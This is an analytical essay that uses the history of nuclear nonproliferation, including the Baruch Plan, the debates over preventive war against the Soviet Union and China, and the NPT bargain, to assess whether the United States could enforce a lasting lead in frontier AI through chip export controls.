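# What the enforcement of nuclear nonproliferation teaches about an AI capability monopoly

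## What is an AI capability monopoly, and why compare it with the nuclear one?

An AI capability monopoly exists when only one state, or firms under its authority, has the most capable AI systems. If a few states share that position, it is an oligopoly. American firms currently lead, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips that such systems run on. Some American officials and analysts want to keep and widen that lead. That would mean enforcing a technological advantage against a large and unwilling rival, perhaps for decades. The longest attempt by states at anything similar is the effort since 1945 to limit nuclear weapons to a few countries.

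Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, pointed out in the magazine Asterisk how unusual that record is. The bomb appeared in the same decade as the jet engine, radar, the microwave oven and the electronic computer, and virtually every other invention of the period has spread around the world. Nine countries have the bomb, and about two dozen keep some ability to build one as a hedge. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.

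Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons have a narrow military use, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that much of the analogy's usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being alike, because it is also useful to learn that a policy that worked on uranium would fail on software. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify copying nuclear institutions for AI.

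### Fissile material and the nuclear-armed states

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei, all within about a millionth of a second. Very few materials can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. In practice, a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile materials, and a state without either can't build one even if it has skilled physicists.

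Mined uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the useful form. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers usually do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, so that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Enrichment is hard to police because the same machines can reach both levels, and reaching reactor grade already takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade. Plutonium instead forms inside reactors that burn uranium, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

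The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps states use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, work much like an audit. A state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration by counting, sampling and filming. The agency cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted, and it has no force of its own, but it can report violators to the UN Security Council. In the 1990s, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme, which showed the weakness of relying on declarations. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and 140 states have accepted it.

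Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The years in this table are those of the first test, except where the note gives another basis.

| State | Year | Note |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Dropped two bombs on Japan that August |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | |
| France | 1960 | |
| China | 1964 | |
| Israel | 1967 | Year of building; Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb |
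| India | 1974 | Called the test peaceful; tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | around 1980 | Approximate year of building; gave up its six weapons from 1989 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Probably able to build a bomb by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | |

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, now that South Africa no longer does. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, in exchange for economic and security assistance.

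### Chips and compute

AI also depends on a scarce physical input, computing power, known as compute. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of simple calculations over text, images and computer code to adjust billions of internal values a little at a time. The finished model needs more calculations whenever someone uses it. AI chips are specialised processors that perform many of these calculations at once, and a leading developer links tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres.

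More compute has generally meant better AI models. Chris McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he described how officials had bet on this pattern before ChatGPT made AI a public subject. Some of his colleagues were certain the pattern would continue. McGuire thought this was a strong possibility, and that the chip controls were worth having even if it didn't.

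The bet was attractive because so few firms can make the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the other advanced equipment. McGuire considers these machines the foundation of American leverage, since nobody can yet produce advanced chips without some US technology.

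### How large the American lead is

The US lead over China was roughly four months, and possibly less, at the latest measurement, in October 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on more than 50 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 158. The research group Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, and at that rate a five-point gain takes a little over four months. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months. At that ratio, five points would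 be closer to two and a half months.

Either figure is low by recent standards. Epoch AI calculated that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. After Kimi K3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that people had been estimating.

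The gap between two models can be small on one test and large on another. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9. On a private CAISI test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Kimi K3's results are uneven too. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models got to 28.5.

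Reports of near-parity tend to use percentages. Caixin Global (2026) cited a 2.7 per cent gap from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months. Five points on Epoch's index is also about 3 per cent of 163, but the percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

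The gap could widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

By the definition above, the United States has a capability monopoly, but a much thinner one than its nuclear monopoly ever was. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, whereas China already has working models, somewhat weaker than the American ones, and many companies building them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months is too short to matter could reasonably call this a duopoly.

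### The argument over keeping the lead

McGuire's case for a large lead is mainly about security. He expects better AI to give its owner the advantage in cyber operations and to improve military decisions, on top of the economic gains. He concedes that China may put AI to use faster, but thinks a lead of 18 to 24 months would make this irrelevant. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, whose work appears in *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, want the United States and its allies to hold the lead together, and would restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz includes in her review, a broader group of states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stayed outside.

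Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, supported the chip controls in 2022 but has since begun to doubt them. He argued that a Chinese lag of three or six months may matter less than how quickly each country builds AI into its economy and armed forces. Daniel Remler of CNAS doubts that the race is the right thing to watch. He thinks advanced Chinese systems threaten US security regardless of which country is ahead, and that policy should start from those risks.

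Others object on grounds of fairness. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to view any plan that locks in one nation's lead in AI the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a club of advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, as critics say the nuclear regime does. If the lead grew to two years, Mallaby's doubt would fade, but the fairness objection would get stronger.

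### Three tests for a tool of enforcement

Export controls, sanctions, security guarantees and air strikes work in such different ways that comparing them requires common measures. The three used here are delay (how long the tool postponed acquisition), legitimacy (whether those it excluded accepted it) and stability (whether it lasted without force).

Delay is the hardest to establish because it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and official forecasts have been wrong in both directions. A US intelligence report of 1949 gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states was too high. Comparing forecasts with events is therefore a poor way to measure delay, since it would imply that American secrecy brought the Soviet bomb forward by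 four years. Better evidence comes from inside a programme, such as a shipment that never arrived or a plant that engineers had to redesign.

A rule's legitimacy depends on whether the states it disadvantages accept it. They show acceptance by joining, letting inspectors in and staying when they could leave. Fear can produce the same behaviour for a while, so it matters what a government does once the threat recedes. Stability is easier to observe. An arrangement is not stable if somebody has to defend it with bombs every few years, even if it may well delay a weapon.

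Making a tool do better on one test can make it do worse on another, as the rules on uranium enrichment show. A worldwide ban on new enrichment plants would have kept many states further from a bomb, but it would also have given a permanent privilege to the countries that already had such plants, and many of the others would have refused the ban. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and signed by 191 states, instead leaves its members free to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. That freedom made the treaty easier to accept but sacrificed some delay, because a member can keep to the rules and still come, as Robichaud put it in Asterisk, within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. In Iran's case, stability suffered as well. Iran built a large enrichment programme while a member of the treaty, and Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

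## Why did the American nuclear monopoly end, and why was force not used to keep it?

The United States had the only atomic bombs for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. During that time it tried to buy up the world's uranium, stopped sharing nuclear knowledge even with Britain, and offered to hand the technology to an international body on terms that Moscow refused. It did not attack the Soviet programme, although some prominent people urged it to. In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's programme but decided against it.

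### Buying the ore and guarding the secret

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, thought the monopoly would last if the United States and its allies controlled the ore. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which secretly bought foreign uranium, mainly from the Belgian Congo, and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. That September Groves predicted that the Trust could control 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world uranium output. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives both figures.

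The share of output mattered less than Groves thought, because a state that wants uranium badly enough can open new mines. The Soviet Union got what it needed, much of it from mines in Czechoslovakia and occupied eastern Germany. Groves had believed that it had only low-grade ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly. Since he treated the Trust as a state secret, few people could check his reasoning. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, his colleague James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point.

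Secrecy about the bomb itself was patchy. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the weapon. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the expense and partly to set limits on what people could say in public. The Soviet secret police translated the report and printed 30,000 copies. Stalin had decided to copy the American method, so even hints about what had worked were useful. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviets much more detailed information.

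Congress then shut out Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped develop the American bomb and already knew much of the work. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and barred sharing nuclear information with other countries. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to cooperate, but most American policymakers did not know about the agreement, and President Truman ignored it when he found out. Britain had already restarted its own project after Hiroshima. The Act may have delayed that project, but Britain tested a bomb in October 1952.

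### The Baruch Plan

While the United States was trying to keep its monopoly, it also offered to give it up. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority produced a plan for international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of it.

The committee assumed that inspections would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States could still have power reactors, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and give up its bombs last.

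Part of the plan depended on Oppenheimer's hope, never realised, that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it would still produce power but could not easily explode. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and Groves agreed with them.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed several terms. The Acheson-Lilienthal version had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council member able to veto it. His plan returned much of the mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted the process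 to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that all states ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

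The two sides disagreed most about the order of the steps. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm first and trust that nobody would cheat. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States went on making bombs, as the newspaper Pravda complained. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made the same criticism, writing that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

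Soviet officials also objected that inspectors would locate nuclear plants that American bombers could then attack. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed.

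In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to defeat it.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make them fail. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Baruch's team believed that without a deal the United States would stay dominant for decades, and preferred this to a compromise. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet half of this account is less certain, because historians have had far less evidence about Moscow's decisions.

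The plan had little legitimacy, but a fairer one might also have failed. Gromyko wrote about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

### How long Washington thought it had

American forecasts of a Soviet bomb varied enormously.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
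| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years |
| Authors of the "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | American monopoly probably lasts until 1956 |
| American public, in a poll | October 1947 | About 60 per cent thought that Russia was already making bombs in quantity |
| US intelligence | 1949 | 1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 |
| Actual first test | August 1949 | |

Bush and Conant's forecast was the closest. The Soviet test took place five years after their memorandum and four years after the first American test. Groves's forecast was far too long, but it had the most influence because people assumed he had the best information. It helped convince Truman in early 1946 that the monopoly would last.

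Contempt for Soviet industry also played a part. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing it with America's was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. A joke in Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Many officials also thought that a country ruined by war could not afford the work. But the researcher Carl Shulman calculated, as Zaidi and Dafoe report, that Soviet national income in 1946 was about 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, so a government that put the bomb ahead of almost everything else could pay for it.

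### The case for attacking the Soviet Union

Several senior American officers, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before Moscow had the bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a well-known military analyst, proposed threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a scheme for world peace. One of his listeners remembered him going further and arguing for a nuclear attack, on the grounds that the two powers would fight sooner or later and that a war in which both had the bomb would be far worse.

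The United States was in a poor position to act on this advice. It had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Secrecy about the stockpile was so strict that a January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs. Planners did not know where many of the targets were, and Soviet nuclear plants were widely scattered. A raid that missed some of the plants would have started a war without ending the programme.

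That war would have been fought largely in Europe. The Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers in Europe outside Britain, while the Soviet army had 175 divisions even after demobilisation. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that Soviet forces would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and that millions of people would have died. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and some policymakers thought that starting a war was against American principles. Many officials also believed that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion without a war, and that expansion worried them more than the Soviet nuclear programme did.

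Overconfidence also helped to keep the peace. A government that expects its monopoly to last 20 years has little reason to start a war over it in the third year. Many policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. The scientists with better forecasts mostly wanted international control, so few people both expected the monopoly to end soon and were willing to attack to keep it. Support for preventive war grew after 1950, when the monopoly was already gone and Soviet bombs had made such a war more dangerous.

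### China, 1963 and 1964

In China's case, the American government studied an attack much more closely. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to one adviser. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane might destroy the Chinese plants. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk, but the documents include contingency plans, approaches to Moscow and discussions of a commando raid.

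In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. The list ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. LeMay, who had favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union, signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman. He called overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and could break any promise made under pressure. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might change this, but they doubted that Moscow would offer any.

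Kennedy's officials asked the Soviets anyway. Bundy raised the subject in May with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who instead complained about an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a part in a NATO nuclear missile force. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping that plan in return for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. He could also hardly work with Washington against another communist state, even though Soviet relations with China were bad.

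Taiwan was keener, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, proposed sending commandos with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether China wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as remote as Baotou, in the north. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba he had approved in 1961. By December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons instead.

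Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the most careful case against an attack. He argued in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could hit China, China could not hit the United States, and Chinese leaders had been cautious in practice. In April 1964 he examined four ways of attacking: American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents already in China, and sabotage teams dropped from the air. He conceded that success might remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and keep Japan from following. But he warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and that China might strike back at Taiwan or at American bases. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would rebuild underground.

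On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for some other reason and of approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either of their countries. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

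American intelligence had been wrong about how China would build its first bomb. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought Baotou was the site of a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Analysts thought that plant was unfinished, but it had produced weapons-grade material by January 1964. The raid on Baotou that Kennedy discussed would have damaged a plant that made materials for enrichment, but not the enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

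George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Robert Johnson had been too relaxed about a Chinese bomb. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China, and that destroying China's programme would discourage other countries from starting their own. The concern about other countries had some basis, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But China did not attack its neighbours under cover of its bomb, as Kennedy had feared it would. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on the programme would have done far more harm than good. In 1969, while Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear plants.

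### The commitment problem

Political scientists often explain preventive war by the commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell developed in 2006. War is destructive, so two states should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. But a rising state that promises moderation will have no reason to keep its promise once it is stronger, so its rival may choose to fight while it still has the advantage. In this theory the danger comes from an expected change in power, whether through a new weapon, economic growth or AI, and not from a large gap in power alone.

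Suppose that states A and B both want a good worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth d today, where d is the discount factor. Holding the good forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 if d is 0.9. A's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 later, after B has grown stronger. The winner keeps the good permanently, but war reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b in every period.

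By attacking now, A can expect (p1 − a)/(1 − d). If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole good, worth 1. From the next period on, B could get 1 − p2 − b by fighting, so it will not accept less than that in a deal. This leaves A with at most p2 + b a period. A therefore gains by attacking if:

(p1 − a)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 + b)/(1 − d)

The numbers in this table are invented. In every row d is 0.9, p1 is 0.7 and b is 0.1.

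| Case | Value of attacking | Most that A can get from peace | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's rise cuts A's chance of winning to 0.4; a = 0.1 | 6 | 5.5 | Attack |
| The same, but war costs A more: a = 0.2 | 5 | 5.5 | Wait |
| a = 0.1 again, but with even odds that B never rises | 6 | 6.85 | Wait, if B concedes enough |

The war in the first row leaves both states worse off than a fixed split would. If A had 0.65 of the good in every period, its share would be worth 6.5 and B's would be worth 3.5, compared with the 2 B can expect from war. But A attacks because it knows that once B has risen, B could get 0.5 a period by fighting and would no longer settle for 0.35.

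If B never rises, peace can be worth up to 8.2 to A. The last row averages that with 5.5 to get 6.85, which assumes even odds. With these numbers, A needs only about a 19 per cent chance that B never rises for waiting to be as good as attacking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues more generally that states have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and that models that leave out their doubts predict too many wars.

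The formula fits the American decisions fairly well, although officials in Washington were not calculating it. For a war with the Soviet Union, a was very high because Western Europe would have suffered the damage, and p1 was low because the United States had few bombs and the targets were uncertain. Groves's forecast also made the fall from p1 to p2 seem distant. For China, a was lower, but Robert Johnson argued that the bomb would hardly change p2.

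The model assumes that victory is permanent, but he estimated that an attack would gain only four or five years. If each period is a year and d is 0.9, the first five years account for about 41 per cent of the value of holding the good for ever. The formula therefore greatly overstates the value of an attack that only delays a rival.

### Hidden programmes and strong rivals

The basic model treats B's rise as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. But a nuclear programme is a choice, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that this changes the result. If A can see B deciding to arm, and would rather attack than let B finish, then B expects to be attacked and does not start, so A never has to carry out the threat. If B can hide its programme, it may hope to finish before A notices. A knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that B is arming.

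By this reasoning, inspections can prevent war as well as proliferation, because they let a state that is not arming prove it. But the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse inspections in 1946, because it was building a bomb and inspectors would have given American planners the target list they lacked.

The threat must also be believable, which means an attack must harm the attacker less than the rival's new strength would. This is a large part of why strong states are seldom attacked. Stalin could keep building his bomb because the United States might have lost its position in Europe in a war to stop him. States less able to retaliate were in more danger. The countries whose nuclear plants Israel or the United States bombed, from Iraq in 1981 to Iran in 2025, were all much weaker than the Soviet Union.

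## Why did most states accept a treaty that let five keep the bomb?

By the end of 1964, five states had tested nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, let those five keep them and required every other member to do without. Ireland had raised the idea at the UN General Assembly in 1958, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, presented identical drafts of the treaty.

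### The terms

| Article | What it says | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | The five, and states that fear a patron will arm their rivals |
| II | All other members may not build or acquire nuclear weapons | The five, and any state whose rivals also join |
| III | Members without the bomb accept safeguards on all their nuclear material | States that want to check on a rival, or to prove their own innocence |
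| IV | Members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology should help the others | States that want reactors, and the firms that sell them |
| V | Members may share cheaply in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | In practice nobody, since interest in such explosions died out |
| VI | All members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | States without the bomb, if the five comply |
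| IX | A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | States unsure of their future security |

Article VI has no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the article obliges states to bring nuclear disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not just hold them, but no one can compel the five to do so.

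The treaty also exempts the five from safeguards. West Germany and others worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so in 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants to inspectors.

Most states found inspections much easier to accept than Stalin had in 1946. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), note that civil nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector in a power station learns very little about the host's tanks and aircraft, so a state that was not building a bomb risked few military secrets by letting inspectors in.

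### What it took to make states join

The political scientist Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the spread of the bomb as the result of many local rivalries. Suppose that two neighbours each decide whether to build one, at cost c. A state that arms alone gains influence worth z, and its neighbour loses the same amount. The payoffs to one of them are:

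| | Neighbour does not build | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build | 0 | −z |
| Builds | z − c | −c |

If z is larger than c, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with −c, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two governments can each want the bomb and also want a world in which neither has it.

The treaty's sponsors can change the outcome with a reward for joining, a, and a penalty for staying out, d. A state joins if a + d is at least z − c. To use invented numbers, suppose c is 4. A state in a mild rivalry, with z at 5, needs a combined incentive of 1, while a state in a bitter rivalry, with z at 10, needs 6. Offering every state 6 would be wasteful. Verdier argues that the superpowers instead offered everyone the same modest terms in the treaty, made separate deals with countries that needed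 more, and punished some of those that would have demanded too much to join.

A state could also join the treaty and cheat. Suppose cheating goes undetected with probability q, and a state caught cheating loses the reward a and suffers a penalty s. With the same payoffs as before, complying is worthwhile only if (1 − q)(a + s) is at least z − c. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the reward and penalty together must be twice as large as under perfect inspection.

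For some countries the treaty alone was enough. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours, and membership gave them easier access to American fuel for research reactors. Verdier thinks some countries like these would have settled for less. Sweden had more to give up. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and easily but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Norway, protected by NATO, ruled out the bomb much earlier than neutral Sweden, which kept a weapons programme until 1972.

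Because many members never wanted a bomb, the length of the membership list says little about how many bombs the treaty prevented.

### Washington and Moscow as partners

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty had to be both a bargain among all its members and a cartel run by the strong, though scholars have long described it as one or the other. Most states would comply by choice, but a few wanted the bomb regardless, and only the superpowers could stop them. Each superpower had to restrain its own friends, and neither would do so alone for fear that the other would take advantage. Coercion also takes substantial resources, and Washington and Moscow could sustain it because they had to use it on only a few countries.

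In this account, the superpowers changed their minds after seeing that allies with their own bombs were much harder to manage. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China had quarrelled openly with Moscow by the time it tested its own.

The drafting of the treaty supports the argument. Moscow most feared a West German bomb, and Washington gave up the NATO missile force that the Soviet ambassador had complained about in 1963. In return, Moscow let the United States keep stationing its nuclear weapons in allied countries. Alberque (2017) found that the two governments worked closely together on Articles I and II so that NATO's arrangements would remain legal. Russia has since accused NATO of breaking the treaty with those arrangements.

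The superpowers kept cooperating after the signing. In 1977 Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow alerted Washington, Western governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found that it fitted their theory.

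The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive. Reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), he argued that trouble with France and China mattered less than the Soviet Union's new ability to hit American cities. Once both sides were vulnerable, they had to stabilise Europe, and that meant settling the German question. He also thinks that both governments put Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. For example, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nuti's first objection is about why the superpowers colluded, not whether they did, but his second shows that they colluded only when it suited them.

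### States that wanted a treaty anyway

Superpower pressure doesn't fully explain why most states accepted the treaty. The dissertation *Into the bargain* disputes accounts that credit American and Soviet dominance or the two countries' improving relations, and it traces the work of small powers as well as great ones. The identical American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Article VI, on disarmament, was added after states without the bomb pressed for it. Latin American governments had already signed a treaty in February 1967 banning nuclear weapons from their region, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined it.

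In Asterisk, Robichaud suggests that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or threats. As the horrors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became known, leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something to avoid. Regional treaties then let each government show its neighbours that it did not want the bomb.

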